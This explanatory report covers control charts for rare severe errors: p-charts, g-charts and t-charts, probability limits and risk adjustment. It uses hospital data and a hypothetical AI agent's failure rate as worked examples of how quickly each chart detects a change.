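# Charting rare severe errors: g-charts, t-charts and how long they take to detect a change

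## Why do ordinary control charts fail when errors are rare?

A control chart is a graph of repeated measurements of a process, in time order, with lines that mark how far the measurements should vary if the process stays the same. Factories use control charts to monitor product quality, and hospitals use them to monitor infections, falls and surgical complications. Walter Shewhart, a physicist and engineer at Bell Laboratories, developed the method in the 1920s. In 1942, W. Edwards Deming, who spread the method worldwide, proposed using it for disease surveillance and harm to patients. The field that grew up around these charts is called statistical process control.

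Ordinary control charts work well for frequent events but badly for harmful events that happen once in hundreds or thousands of cases, and the reasons are mostly arithmetical.

### Telling a change from chance

Shewhart's starting point was that every process varies, even when nobody changes it. In *Statistical Process Control*, a 2024 introduction for health services, Mohammed shows this by writing the letter "a" seven times with the same hand, pen and paper. No two match, and their differences have common causes, which are part of the process itself. He then writes another "a" with his left hand, and it looks plainly different from the rest. That difference has a special cause, which comes from outside the usual process.

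The two kinds of variation need different responses. If a special cause made a month bad, someone should look for it and remove it. If common causes did, there is nothing particular to find, and only a change to the whole process will bring better months. A hospital wastes effort on noise if it looks for an explanation of every bad month, but it will miss real changes if it puts every bad month down to luck.

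A process that shows only common-cause variation is "in control", but it may still perform badly. Benneyan (2001), in *Design, Use, and Performance of Statistical Control Charts for Clinical Process Improvement*, imagines a hospital where one medication in two causes an adverse event, month after month. A control chart of that hospital would give no signal.

The chart has a centre line at the average and a control limit on either side to separate the two kinds of variation. A point beyond a control limit counts as evidence that the process has changed. Shewhart recommended three-sigma limits, which lie three standard deviations above and below the average. If the process stays the same and its measurements follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), 99.73% of them fall between these limits and 0.135% fall beyond each one.

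Control charts generally set their limits at three standard deviations, rather than the two usual in medical research, because they repeat the test at every point. Benneyan, Lloyd and Plsek (2003), in *Statistical process control as a tool for research and healthcare improvement*, calculate that a 25-point chart with three-sigma limits has a 6.5% chance of at least one false alarm. With two-sigma limits the chance is about 72%. (Their paper prints 27.7%, which is the chance of no false alarm in 25 points.) According to Benneyan, calculations for many industries usually put the most economical limits between 2.5 and 3.5 standard deviations, though he thought healthcare needed its own research on this.

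### The p-chart

Here, a severe failure is an event harmful enough that people investigate every occurrence, such as an injury to a patient or an AI agent deleting a company's live data. An opportunity is one unit in which a severe failure could occur, such as a surgical operation or an agent's task. The failure rate is the probability of a severe failure per opportunity, and the baseline rate, p0, is the failure rate when nothing has changed.

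The usual chart for failures is the p-chart. Its maker divides the record into periods, often weeks or months, and plots the proportion of opportunities in each period that failed. The three-sigma limits are

p0 ± 3√(p0(1 − p0)/n)

where n is the number of opportunities in the period. The term p0(1 − p0) is the variance of a single yes-or-no outcome. Dividing it by n gives the variance of the proportion, and the square root turns that into a standard deviation, so busier periods have narrower limits. The formula takes for granted that every opportunity carries the same probability of failure and that one failure does not make another more likely. When p0 and n are small, the lower limit comes out negative. No proportion can be negative, so the maker draws the limit at zero.

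This causes little trouble when failures are common. In Benneyan's example of a hospital where 9% of operations lead to a wound infection, 92 operations a month are enough to raise the lower limit above zero.

### An agent that fails once in a thousand tasks

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks, such as editing code or updating a database, with little supervision. Suppose an agent does 500 tasks a week and one task in 1,000 ends in a severe failure. It then averages 0.5 severe failures a week. About 61% of weeks have none, 30% have one, 7.6% have two, and 1.4% have three or more.

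In failures per week, the limits are 0.5 ± 3√(500 × 0.001 × 0.999), or 0.5 ± 2.1, so the upper limit is about 2.6. Any week with three or more failures crosses it, and chance alone produces such a week 1.4% of the time. If the counts followed a bell curve, chance would cross the upper limit only 0.135% of the time, about a tenth as often. The chart therefore gives a false alarm about every 70 weeks instead of every 14 years.

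Ordinary control charts fail when errors are rare because the three-sigma rule suits a symmetrical distribution, while counts with an average of 0.5 pile up at zero and trail off to the right. Argoti and Carrión, in *A heuristic method for obtaining quasi ARL-unbiased p-Charts*, call this mismatch a major flaw of the standard p-chart. They find that when the failure rate is below about 0.2, the chance of crossing each limit is often far from its nominal value, even with large samples.

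Probability limits can repair the upper limit. The *PCHART Statement* manual page for SAS, a statistical package, describes these limits, which the software calculates from the assumed distribution to give a chosen false-alarm probability. For the agent, the chart would signal at four failures in a week instead of three, and chance alone produces four or more in 0.17% of weeks. This makes the chart less sensitive. If the agent's failure rate doubled, 8% of weeks would have three or more failures, but only 1.9% would have four or more.

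The lower limit can't be repaired in the same way. The best possible week has no severe failures, but at the baseline rate six weeks in ten already have none. Even if the agent became perfectly safe, no single week could show that it had improved.

The same thing happens with hospital data. *SPC Charts for Rare Events*, a chapter of an online textbook, uses a record of 2,193 births to first-time mothers, of which 16 (0.7%) involved asphyxia, a dangerous lack of oxygen. On the chapter's p-chart of these births by fortnight, more than half the points are zero, and so is the lower limit.

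Control charts also have supplementary rules for patterns inside the limits. A common one treats eight points in a row on the same side of the centre line as a signal, and Benneyan shows that it can detect an improvement on charts with a lower limit of zero. If each point were equally likely to fall on either side, eight in a row below the line would have a probability of 0.4%. But the agent averages 0.5 failures a week, so every week without a failure is below the line, and eight such weeks in a row have a probability of 1.8%. For this agent, the rule therefore gives false alarms far more often than its users would suppose. Drawing the centre line at the median makes things worse. In the births data the median is zero, so no point can be below it, and the chart shows one endless run that a reader could mistake for a shift.

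### Longer periods

The obvious remedy is to count over more than a week. The lower limit rises above zero once the expected number of failures exceeds three standard deviations, that is, once np0 > 3√(np0(1 − p0)). Squaring both sides and simplifying gives

n > 9(1 − p0)/p0

The agent would need 8,991 tasks per period to meet this requirement, or 18 weeks of work. The requirement grows as the failure rate shrinks. Benneyan's tables give 892 opportunities per period at a failure rate of 1% and 3,592 at 0.25%, and he calls it an "ironic dilemma" that better processes need more data.

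He also gives two less demanding rules. One requires enough opportunities that no more than 5% of points are zero. The other requires at least five expected failures per period, so that the distribution is roughly bell-shaped. Neither guarantees a lower limit above zero. The table applies all three rules to the agent, rounding the tasks to whole weeks. Its last column allows for 25 points, the minimum Benneyan thinks is enough to conclude that a process is stable.

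| Tasks per period | Length of period | Average failures | Periods with none | Chance of a false alarm at the upper limit | Lower limit above zero? | Time to collect 25 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 week | 0.5 | 61% | 1.4% | No | 6 months |
| 3,000 (few zeros) | 6 weeks | 3 | 5% | 0.4% | No | 2.9 years |
| 5,000 (five failures) | 10 weeks | 5 | 0.7% | 0.5% | No | 4.8 years |
| 9,000 (lower limit above zero) | 18 weeks | 9 | 0.01% | 0.5% | Yes, barely | 8.6 years |

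Longer periods remove the zeros and lower the false alarm rate, though never to 0.135%, but they also delay detection. Suppose the agent's failure rate doubles on the first day of an 18-week period. About 18 severe failures will happen before the chart plots a point for that period, and that point has only a little better than an even chance of crossing the upper limit, which is also 18.

The lower limit is hardly more useful, even though it is now above zero. It is so close to zero that only a period with no failures falls below it. If the agent's failure rate halved, 1.1% of periods would have no failures, or about one every 30 years.

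Grouping also discards information. Nine severe failures spread evenly over 18 weeks give the same point, on the centre line, as nine that all fall in the last two weeks. In his 2006 review, *The Use of Control Charts in Health-Care and Public-Health Surveillance*, Woodall makes the same criticism of methods that group births into arbitrary time intervals before looking for a rise in malformations. He writes that methods that use each birth as it comes are more efficient and avoid the delay that grouping causes.

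People who learn about these charts through software may get little warning of these problems. *Data considerations for P Chart*, from the statistical package Minitab, advises that periods must be large enough for accurate limits and gives a minimum of nine items when 6% are defective. That is an average of 0.54 failures per period, about the same as the agent's 0.5, and 57% of such periods would have none. Minitab's page on charts for rare events, *Overview for G Chart*, does warn that a p-chart may need months or even years of data to detect a change for the worse.

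### From rates to gaps

The alternative is to plot the gap between one severe failure and the next, measured in opportunities or elapsed time, instead of counting failures per period. An agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks has gaps that average 1,000 tasks. Each severe failure adds a point to the chart as soon as it happens, so there are no empty weeks and no need to choose a period length. Benneyan and colleagues give the example of a surgical team that plots the number of operations between wound infections and can assess each infection when it occurs instead of at the end of the month. A chart that counts opportunities between failures is called a g-chart.

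Charting the gaps between severe failures instead of their rate moves the difficulty from detecting a fall in the rate to detecting a rise. On a p-chart, improvement pushes the points down towards zero, where there is no room left for a signal. On a chart of gaps, improvement makes the gaps longer, and a gap can grow without limit. Deterioration makes the gaps shorter and crowds them against the bottom of the chart, where there is little room for a signal.

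*SPC Charts for Rare Events* therefore recommends using the two charts together, with the p-chart to detect deterioration and the chart of gaps to detect improvement. Benneyan, by contrast, holds that charts of gaps have better statistical properties than conventional charts for detecting both increases and decreases in rare events, provided that they use probability limits when the aim is to detect an increase.

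How much this disagreement matters depends on which change someone wants to detect. A surgical team that has changed how it prepares patients' skin mainly wants to know whether infections have become rarer. The operator of a newly updated agent is mainly concerned with whether severe failures have become more common, and the agent keeps working while the operator waits for the answer.

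## How does a g-chart work?

A g-chart has one point for each severe failure after the first, and the point's height is the gap, the number of tasks since the previous failure. If an agent fails on its 400th, 1,900th and 2,000th tasks, its chart has two points, at 1,500 and 100. To judge whether the drop to 100 reflects a real change, the operator has to know how widely gaps vary when nothing has changed. This can be calculated from the p-chart's two assumptions, that the probability of failure is constant and that failures are independent.

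### How gaps vary by chance

Call the probability of failure p. For a gap of exactly k tasks, the agent must complete k − 1 tasks safely and then fail on the next. Each safe task has probability 1 − p, and the probabilities of independent events multiply, so

P(gap = k) = (1 − p)^(k − 1) × p

Statisticians call this the geometric distribution, because each probability is a fixed fraction of the one before it. The probability that a gap is longer than k is simpler still, since it only requires k safe tasks in a row:

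P(gap > k) = (1 − p)^k

When p is small, (1 − p)^k is very close to e^(−kp), where e is about 2.718. Adding up (1 − p)^k for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on gives the average gap, which is 1/p. The baseline gap is the average gap at the baseline rate, 1/p0, which is 1,000 tasks for the agent that fails once in 1,000.

The standard deviation of the gap is √(1 − p)/p, which is almost exactly the average gap when failures are rare. For this agent it is 999.5 tasks. The gaps are also very lopsided. The most likely gap is a single task, and every longer gap is slightly less likely than the one before. About 63% of the agent's gaps are shorter than average, and half are no longer than 693 tasks. One in ten is 105 tasks or fewer, and one in twenty is longer than 3,000. Their skewness, a standard measure of lopsidedness, is about 2, compared with 0 for the bell curve.

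The distribution is also memoryless, so an agent that has completed 3,000 tasks safely is exactly as likely to fail on its next task as one that has just failed. Two failures close together are therefore not in themselves a sign of trouble.

Park and Wang (2021), in *A note on the g and h control charts*, trace charts of such gaps to a 1992 paper by Kaminsky, Benneyan and colleagues in a journal of industrial quality control. Benneyan brought the charts to hospitals with two 2001 papers on monitoring harm to patients. When Woodall reviewed the field in 2006, health care used these charts much more than industry did, although industrial statisticians had published much research on them. Popular textbooks and Minitab did not yet include them.

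### Three-sigma limits and the births record

The simplest g-chart follows Shewhart's rule and sets its limits three standard deviations from the average:

1/p ± 3√(1 − p)/p

In practice nobody knows p, so the maker of the chart estimates the limits from x̄, the average of the recorded gaps. *SPC Charts for Rare Events* sets the limits at x̄ ± 3√(x̄(x̄ + 1)) and applies them to the cases of asphyxia among 2,193 births.

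The chart maker sorts the births by time and numbers them, then subtracts the number of each affected birth from the number of the next affected birth. Sixteen cases give 15 gaps, which average about 129 deliveries. Three standard deviations are 3√(129 × 130), or about 388. The upper limit is therefore about 129 + 388 = 517 deliveries, which matches the chapter's figure of 518 apart from rounding. Because 129 − 388 is negative, the chart maker draws the lower limit at zero.

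Dividing 2,193 births by 16 cases would give an average of 137 instead of 129, because it would include about 260 births that came before the first case or after the last one and so belong to no completed gap.

A gap can be counted in two ways. The chapter includes the affected birth, so two affected births in a row have a gap of 1. Other charts count only the unaffected births in between, so the gap is 0. Park and Wang's formulas cover both. Including the affected birth raises the average gap x̄ by one but doesn't change the true standard deviation, so the formula for estimating the standard deviation from x̄ depends on which count is used. It is √(x̄(x̄ − 1)) for gaps that include the affected birth and √(x̄(x̄ + 1)) for gaps that leave it out.

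The chapter therefore uses one convention with the other's formula, which raises its upper limit by about three deliveries. This hardly matters when gaps average 129 deliveries, but for a complication that affects one patient in five, the same mistake would raise the upper limit from about 18 patients to 21. In this report, a gap includes the failed opportunity, so the average gap is exactly 1/p.

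### Why three-sigma limits mislead

The standard deviation of a gap is almost equal to its average, so the upper three-sigma limit is always close to four times the average gap. The chance that a gap exceeds this limit is about e^(−4), or 1.8%, which is more than 13 times the 0.135% for a bell curve. The agent has a severe failure every two weeks on average, so its chart would give a false alarm about every two years, rather than every 28 years as it would under a bell curve. If the process didn't change, 37% of charts with 25 gaps would have at least one point above the limit.

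All these false alarms wrongly indicate an improvement. A surgical team that had just changed how it prepares patients' skin could easily mistake one for proof that the change worked.

A three-sigma g-chart with one gap per point has no lower limit for rare errors. The limit would be above zero only if the average gap exceeded three standard deviations, which requires p > 8/9. Longer periods can raise a p-chart's lower limit above zero, but this g-chart has no equivalent remedy.

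The h-chart reduces the problem by plotting the average of each successive set of n gaps. (In Park and Wang's formulas, the g-chart plots the total of each set, and the g-chart with a point for every failure is the case where n = 1.) An average of n gaps has a standard deviation √n times smaller than that of one gap, and its distribution is less lopsided. Albers, a mathematician at the University of Twente, recommends waiting for several failures because single gaps are slow to reveal a moderate rise in the failure rate. He shows that the best number to wait for depends on the size of the rise.

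Averaging does not fix the three-sigma rule, though. The agent's lower limit would be above zero only with at least nine gaps per point. Nine gaps take about 9,000 tasks, or 18 weeks, which is as long as the p-chart needed. Even then, 0.7% of the points would fall above the upper limit by chance.

### Probability limits

A better remedy is to calculate probability limits from the geometric distribution, aiming for 0.135% of values beyond each limit, or 0.27% in all, as with three-sigma limits on a bell curve.

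For the upper limit U, the chance of a longer gap must be 0.00135, so (1 − p)^U = 0.00135. Taking logarithms gives

U = ln(0.00135)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 6.6/p

For the lower limit L, the chance of a gap of L or shorter must be 0.00135, so 1 − (1 − p)^L = 0.00135. For small p this gives

L ≈ 0.00135/p

The upper limit is therefore 6.6 average gaps instead of four, and the lower limit is about 1/700 of an average gap. The table shows both kinds of limit for the births and for agents with two different failure rates.

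| Process | Average gap | Median gap | Three-sigma upper limit | Gap that signals a rise in failures (probability limit) | Gap that signals a fall in failures (probability limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Births, 1 case in 129 | 129 | 89 | 518 | None is short enough | More than about 850 |
| Agent, 1 failure in 1,000 | 1,000 | 693 | About 4,000 | 1 | More than about 6,600 |
| Agent, 1 failure in 10,000 | 10,000 | 6,931 | About 40,000 | 13 or fewer | More than about 66,000 |

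For the agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks, a gap must last 13 weeks without a severe failure to exceed the upper limit, compared with eight weeks for the three-sigma limit. The higher limit makes false signals of improvement much rarer, but it also makes real improvements harder to detect. If the agent's failure rate halved, 14% of its gaps would exceed the three-sigma limit of 4,000 tasks, and only 3.7% would exceed the higher limit of 6,600.

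The lower limit for the same agent is 1.35 tasks. The shortest possible gap is one task, so the chart signals deterioration only when the agent fails on two tasks in a row. By chance, one failure in 1,000 is immediately followed by another. Among the births, 0.8% of cases would be immediately followed by another by chance, which is too often to count as a signal, so that chart has no working lower limit even with probability limits.

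If the agent's failure rate doubled, the chance of two failures in a row would only double, from 0.1% to 0.2%. The probability limits that Benneyan recommends create a lower limit where Shewhart's rule gives none, but that limit has very little power to detect such an increase when the user looks at one point at a time. *SPC Charts for Rare Events* is therefore right to advise keeping a p-chart alongside the g-chart.

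Software makers have largely accepted the case for probability limits. SigmaXL, a statistics add-in for Excel, offers both an approximate version of the chart and one with probability limits, usually set at 0.00135 on each side. Its guide, *Rare Events G Chart*, recommends the version with probability limits to control false alarms. Snow, who wrote the g-chart functions for a package in the statistical language R, explains in his notes for users that the geometric distribution is "quite skewed", so it is best to specify a probability instead of a multiple of the standard deviation. In industrial quality control, Xie and Goh (1997) had taken the same approach in *The use of probability limits for process control based on geometric distribution*, noting that the traditional chart of counts per period gives too many false alarms when the geometric distribution fits better.

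### Reading the chart

On a g-chart, higher points are better, and a point above the upper limit is evidence that failures have become rarer. People who are used to charts of infections or injuries, where higher points are worse, have to interpret high points the opposite way.

Every point on the chart, even the highest, marks a new severe failure. No points appear between failures, so the chart can look out of date just when the process is doing best. The user does not have to wait for the next failure, though, because once the count since the last one passes the upper limit, the next point is certain to fall above it. A reader commenting on *Working with Rare Events* (Wheeler, 2011), a column by a consulting statistician, describes plotting a "ghost point" whenever he updates his chart, to show where the next point would fall if an event happened a minute later.

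The user can also look for runs of points on one side of the centre line, but only if the centre line is the median. If it is the average, 63% of points fall below it by chance. The probability of eight in a row below the line is then 2.5%, compared with 0.4% for a median, so the chart gives false alarms of deterioration. The probability of eight in a row above the line is only 0.03%, so real improvements are easy to miss.

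Using the median as the centre line puts half the points on each side and restores the 0.4% chance in both directions. *SPC Charts for Rare Events* uses the median of the recorded gaps, while SigmaXL multiplies the average by 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2). If the count for each gap includes the failure, the median gap is never zero, unlike the median on the births p-chart.

### Would a plainer chart do as well?

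Some practitioners think the g-chart is unnecessary and plot the gaps on an individuals chart, the general-purpose chart for single measurements. Its centre line is the ordinary average of the points, and its limits lie 2.66 times the average moving range above and below that line. The moving range is the absolute difference between successive points. This method gives three-sigma limits on bell-shaped data and needs no assumption about failure rates.

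SPC for Excel's *The g Chart vs the Individuals Chart* (2021) compares the two charts on days between infections in an intensive care unit. The 14 gaps before the hospital changed its procedures averaged 13.9 days, and the 11 gaps afterwards ranged from 41 to 87 days. The individuals chart has an upper limit of about 36 days, which every new gap exceeds, so it detects the change at the first one. The g-chart has an upper limit of about 102 days, which none of the gaps exceeds. The g-chart detects the improvement only through a run of points above the median, and eight such points took 500 days to collect. SPC for Excel also objects that the g-chart's high upper limit squeezes the points together at the bottom, and considers the individuals chart the best option for these data.

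The infections were spaced more evenly than the geometric distribution predicts, though, so the g-chart's limits were too wide. If infections had come at random, the standard deviation of the first 14 gaps should have been about 14 days, but it was about 7. None of the gaps was shorter than five days, which would happen by chance about one time in 100.

The individuals chart does worse when the gaps do follow the geometric distribution. Their average moving range is almost equal to the average gap, so the upper limit lies at about 3.66 average gaps. By chance, 2.6% of gaps exceed that limit, which is even more than with the three-sigma g-chart. In a chart of 25 points, the probability of at least one false alarm is close to a half. Benneyan lists using individuals charts for discrete or non-normal data among the common errors in this field.

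Wheeler (2026), the best-known defender of the individuals chart, argues in *Hazardous Ideas About Charts for Individual Values* that the chart does not need bell-shaped data. He says that Shewhart wanted the probability of a false alarm to be economically small, not fixed, and that about 99% to 100% of values lie within three standard deviations of the average whatever their distribution. To test this, he dropped beads through a board of pins that he had partly blocked to skew the results. Ten charts of 25 beads each gave one false alarm in 250 points. When he shifted the process by two standard deviations, all ten charts detected it.

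The test does not work well for gaps between rare failures. Only 98.2% of geometric gaps lie within three standard deviations of the average, and their false-alarm rate on an individuals chart is more than six times the rate Wheeler found with his beads. Shrinking gaps are the change that matters most for safety, but the average gap cannot shrink by two standard deviations. It is only about one standard deviation above zero, so even an agent that failed on every task would reduce it by no more than one.

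Another method for detecting deterioration converts each gap between events into a rate. Wheeler's 1996 column *Charts for Rare Events* applies it to eight chemical or other spills in one department over 55 months. The yearly rate is 1.13 for the first of the seven gaps and 3.17 for the last. The average is 1.77 spills a year and the upper limit is 2.89, so the last point signals an increase. A chart of spills per month doesn't signal this increase.

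But a rate of 3.17 spills a year corresponds to a gap of 115 days, and the gaps averaged 229 days. If spills came at random at a steady rate, about 40% of gaps would be that short. The spills had been coming closer together for four years, so Wheeler may well have been right about the department, but a single gap of 115 days was weak evidence for that conclusion.

Woodall, Mao and Ginther (2017) simulated a version of this approach that uses two individuals charts, one plotting the counts between events to detect improvement and the other plotting their reciprocals to detect deterioration. When the charts used averages, a high proportion had ineffective limits because extreme values inflated the estimated standard deviation. For instance, a gap of two tasks becomes a rate of one in two, 500 times the agent's true rate. Using medians avoided this problem but produced too many false alarms.

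In the comments on Wheeler's 2011 column, a reader who signed as JStats calculated that 18.3% of random gaps would fall outside the limits Wheeler had drawn on a chart of infections. Wheeler had marked 20% of the points as signals. He replied that people have to use a control chart to check whether the data come from one consistent process before they can fit a probability distribution to them. JStats answered that Shewhart's own examples were all roughly "moundish", and that none was as skewed as gaps usually are.

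Wheeler is right that limits from the geometric distribution mean little if the failure rate was drifting. But a steady process with random failures gives false alarms at some rate, whether or not the user calculates it, and that rate is high when gaps are plotted on an individuals chart. A rough check is to compare the standard deviation of the recorded gaps with their average, since the two should be about equal for random failures at a steady rate. If the standard deviation is much smaller, as with the infections, the g-chart's limits are too wide. If it is much larger, the failures probably come in clusters or the rate has been changing, and the g-chart will give too many false alarms.

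## When should the chart measure time instead of cases?

A t-chart plots the time between one severe failure and the next, whereas a g-chart plots the number of opportunities between them (*Rare Event Control Charts*, a 2021 manual page for the statistics package JMP). A t-chart is easier to start because it needs only the dates of the failures. But the time between failures also changes with the workload, so an operator who can count opportunities should usually do so.

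### Exponential gaps

Statisticians call failures that arrive independently and at a constant rate a Poisson process. The gaps between them follow the exponential distribution, the continuous counterpart of the geometric distribution. If the average gap is m, the probability that a gap lasts longer than t is

P(gap > t) = e^(−t/m)

As with the g-chart, the standard deviation of the gaps equals their average, and the time since the last failure doesn't affect how much longer the next one will take.

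In *Synthetic-Type Control Charts for Time-Between-Events Monitoring*, Fang, Khoo and Lee (2013) credit Chan and colleagues with the continuous version of the chart and add that the "time" can be another quantity, such as length, volume or weight. For example, a cable factory could plot the metres of cable between flaws.

With the same 0.135% chance beyond each limit as on the g-chart, the exact probability limits are:

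lower limit = −m × ln(1 − 0.00135) ≈ 0.00135m

upper limit = −m × ln(0.00135) ≈ 6.608m

The centre line is the median, 0.693m. An agent that does 500 tasks a week and fails one in 1,000 averages 14 days between failures, so its chart's limits are 27 minutes and about 93 days. SigmaZone's *Math Details*, the documentation for an Excel add-in, warns that in practice only the upper limit can flag a point, so the t-chart, like the g-chart, is weak at detecting deterioration.

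### Nelson's method

Many t-charts use an approximation that the statistician Lloyd Nelson published in 1994. It transforms the gaps so that they are roughly bell-shaped, which makes an ordinary individuals chart suitable for them. SigmaXL's *Control Chart Templates* sets out the steps:

1. Raise each gap to the power 1/3.6.
2. Calculate the centre line and limits of an individuals chart from the transformed gaps.
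3. Raise those three values to the power 3.6, which turns them back into days.

The power 1/3.6 comes from the Weibull distribution, a family of curves whose form depends on a number called the shape. Raising exponentially distributed gaps to this power gives a Weibull distribution with a shape of 3.6, which is almost symmetrical. McCool and Joyner-Motley, in *Control charts applicable when the fraction nonconforming is small*, compare this with taking logarithms. Taking logarithms overcorrects, replacing the long tail of high values with a long tail of low ones.

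Suppose the agent's operator has recorded seven severe failures in 2026:

| Date of failure | Gap (days) | Gap to the power 1/3.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January | – | – |
| 9 January | 4 | 1.47 |
| 30 January | 21 | 2.33 |
| 3 March | 32 | 2.62 |
| 14 March | 11 | 1.95 |
| 16 March | 2 | 1.21 |
| 30 March | 14 | 2.08 |

The transformed gaps average 1.94 and their average moving range is 0.685, so the limits are 1.94 ± 2.66 × 0.685, or 0.12 and 3.76. Raising these to the power 3.6 to convert them back to time gives limits of less than a minute and about 118 days.

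The gaps average 14 days, so the exact formula gives an upper limit of 93 days instead. If the next failure came on 20 July, after 112 days, the exact chart would signal an improvement and Nelson's would not. Part of the difference comes from having only six gaps. But even with a long record of exponential gaps, Nelson's upper limit settles at about 7.4 times the average gap, compared with 6.6 times for the exact limit. Chance alone produces a gap above Nelson's limit about 0.06% of the time, less than half the intended rate, so Nelson's chart gives fewer false signals of improvement but is slower to detect a real one.

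This is probably much of the reason *SPC Charts for Rare Events* calls the 190-day upper limit on its t-chart of births data "unnaturally wide". The chapter suggests that asphyxia cases may not suit a t-chart because they are discrete cases rather than random events. That should matter little here, because with one case in about 129 deliveries the geometric and exponential distributions are almost identical. A limit at seven or more average gaps looks wide beside the three-sigma limit on the chapter's g-chart, which is too low at about four.

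### Two failures at the same time

If the operator records only dates, two failures on the same day have a gap of zero. For random failures 14 days apart on average, about 3.5% of gaps would be zero, and more than half of charts with 25 gaps would contain at least one zero.

On a chart with exact limits, a gap of zero days falls below the lower limit and gives a false signal of deterioration. On Nelson's chart, the gap is still zero after the transformation, far below every other value, so it inflates the moving ranges on either side of it. If the agent's failure of 16 March had happened on 14 March, the gaps of 2 and 14 days would become 0 and 16. The average gap would still be 14 days, but Nelson's upper limit would rise from 118 days to about 307.

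SigmaXL therefore tells users to keep zeros out of the data. The best remedy is to record the time of each failure, so that two failures an hour apart have a gap of 0.04 days instead of zero. If only dates are available, *SPC Charts for Rare Events* suggests counting the whole days between failures and plotting them on a g-chart. Deleting the zero would remove the shortest gap and make the process look safer than it is.

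### Gaps that are not exponential

The exponential distribution assumes that a failure is equally likely at every moment. Bearings wear out, so the longer they have run, the more likely they are to fail. A system that engineers have repaired badly may be most likely to fail just after the repair. The Weibull distribution can describe both:

P(gap > t) = e^(−(t/s)^c)

Here s is the scale, which stretches or shrinks the gaps, and c is the shape. When c is 1, this is the exponential distribution. As the wait gets longer, a failure becomes more likely if c is above 1 and less likely if c is below 1. *Estimated Phase II Weibull control chart for monitoring times between events* (Negi, 2025) gives the probability limits as s × 0.00135^(1/c) and s × 6.608^(1/c) for the usual false-alarm probability. The table converts them into average gaps.

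| Shape | How failures come | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | In clusters | About a millionth of an average gap | 21.8 average gaps |
| 1 | At random (exponential) | 1/740 of an average gap | 6.6 average gaps |
| 2 | At fairly regular intervals | 1/24 of an average gap | 2.9 average gaps |

The evenly spaced intensive-care infections from the previous section show how much the shape can matter. Their gaps correspond to a shape of about 2, so a Weibull chart would put the upper limit at about 40 days and, like the individuals chart, would have signalled at the first gap after the hospital changed its procedures.

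A chart with a fitted shape can't show whether the waits are getting longer, although SigmaZone, which fits the shape by default, claims that it can. The shape describes how the chance of failure changes during a single wait, and the fit ignores the order of the gaps, so shuffling them would give the same shape. A changing failure rate can also look like clustering. If the gaps averaged two weeks in the first half of a record and six in the second, a Weibull fit would give a shape of roughly 0.85 and an upper limit between eight and nine times the average gap. The improvement would raise the limit and make the next improvement harder to detect.

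### When the workload changes

Suppose an agent does w tasks a day and each has a probability p of ending in a severe failure. The average gap between failures is 1/p tasks, or 1/(p × w) days. A t-chart responds to the product of failure rate and workload, so a change in failure rate looks the same as a change in workload. The table shows four situations.

| Situation | Tasks per week | Failure rate | Average gap in tasks | Average gap in days |
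|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 500 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 14 |
| Workload triples | 1,500 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 4.7 |
| Workload triples, agent three times safer | 1,500 | 1 in 3,000 | 3,000 | 14 |
| Workload falls to a third, agent three times more dangerous | 167 | 1 in 333 | 333 | 14 |

When the workload triples and the agent stays the same, 87.5% of its gaps fall below the old median of 9.7 days. After about 15 gaps on average, or ten weeks, the t-chart has eight points in a row below the centre line and wrongly signals that the agent has become more dangerous. The g-chart doesn't change. The last two rows are more worrying, because the agent's safety has changed threefold and the t-chart looks the same as before.

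SigmaXL's tutorial data on surgical infections have the same weakness. Infections occurred about every eight days before the hospital's improvement efforts and about every 26 days afterwards. The tutorial treats the t-chart's signal as confirmation that the efforts worked, but the chart would look much the same if the hospital had instead done a third as many operations.

Small changes in workload have little effect on a t-chart. The average of 25 exponential gaps has a standard error of 20% of the mean, so a 10% rise in workload is hard to distinguish from chance variation. A t-chart is a reasonable choice for a ward that treats roughly the same number of patients every month, but a poor one for an agent whose use is growing quickly.

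### When time is the right measure

One reason to measure time is that nobody can count the opportunities for an error. *t: Time Between Events*, a guide from an Australian health department, recommends the t-chart for data with no concept of a "non-event", where nobody records anything until something goes wrong. For example, a factory may log every injury to its workers but not every moment when one could have happened. Oddly, the guide's own example is days between deaths in surgery, even though each operation is an opportunity and a hospital could normally count them.

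Time is also the better measure when the danger depends on time. A buried pipeline corrodes whether or not oil is flowing through it, and an agent that watches a computer network around the clock has no separate tasks to count. People exposed to the harm may also care about how often failures occur over time. If an agent's workload triples while its failure rate per task stays constant, its users suffer three times as many severe failures a year. The t-chart correctly shows that failures have become more frequent, but this doesn't mean the agent has become worse at its work.

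### Correcting for uneven exposure

When the workload is uneven but can be estimated, the chart can replace calendar time with a measure that grows faster when more can go wrong. The simplest is the expected number of failures. Each task adds its baseline probability of failure, so 1,000 tasks with a probability of 0.001 each together add one expected failure. If the baseline still holds, the gaps between failures on this scale are approximately exponential with an average of 1, whatever the workload, so the limits stay at 0.00135 and 6.608 expected failures.

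Five days of work add 0.36 expected failures when the agent does 500 tasks a week, and 1.07 when it does 1,500. If the operator knows the exact number of tasks, charting expected failures is the same as using a g-chart in different units. It is more useful when the operator knows the workload only roughly, for instance from the agent's running time.

The same clock can adjust for differences in risk between tasks. Suppose 80% of the agent's tasks are routine and fail at a rate of 0.0005, while 20% are risky and fail at a rate of 0.003. The overall failure rate is 0.001. If the share of risky tasks rises to 60%, the overall rate doubles, although the agent is no worse at either kind of task. The gaps between failures on a g-chart then get shorter. If the clock advances by 0.0005 for each routine task and 0.003 for each risky one, the average gap stays at 1.

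Statisticians call this risk adjustment, and it matters most in medicine, where some patients are much sicker than others. The chart in *CGR-CUSUM* (2022) adds up the expected failures of all patients still at risk after surgery, so the total grows faster at a hospital with more patients or sicker ones. Failures on the first or second day after surgery made the chart jump so far that it almost always signalled, much like the problem near-zero gaps cause for a t-chart. To deal with this, the paper assumed that no hospital's failure rate could be more than six times the baseline.

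Ahmad, Ahmadi Nadi and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk-Adjusted Monitoring of Time Between Events*, let the expected rate vary with risk factors and the age of the system. In their model the system keeps ageing after a repair, whereas the Weibull chart resets its age to zero after every failure. At each failure, they calculate new limits from the time of the previous failure and the risk factors recorded at the current one.

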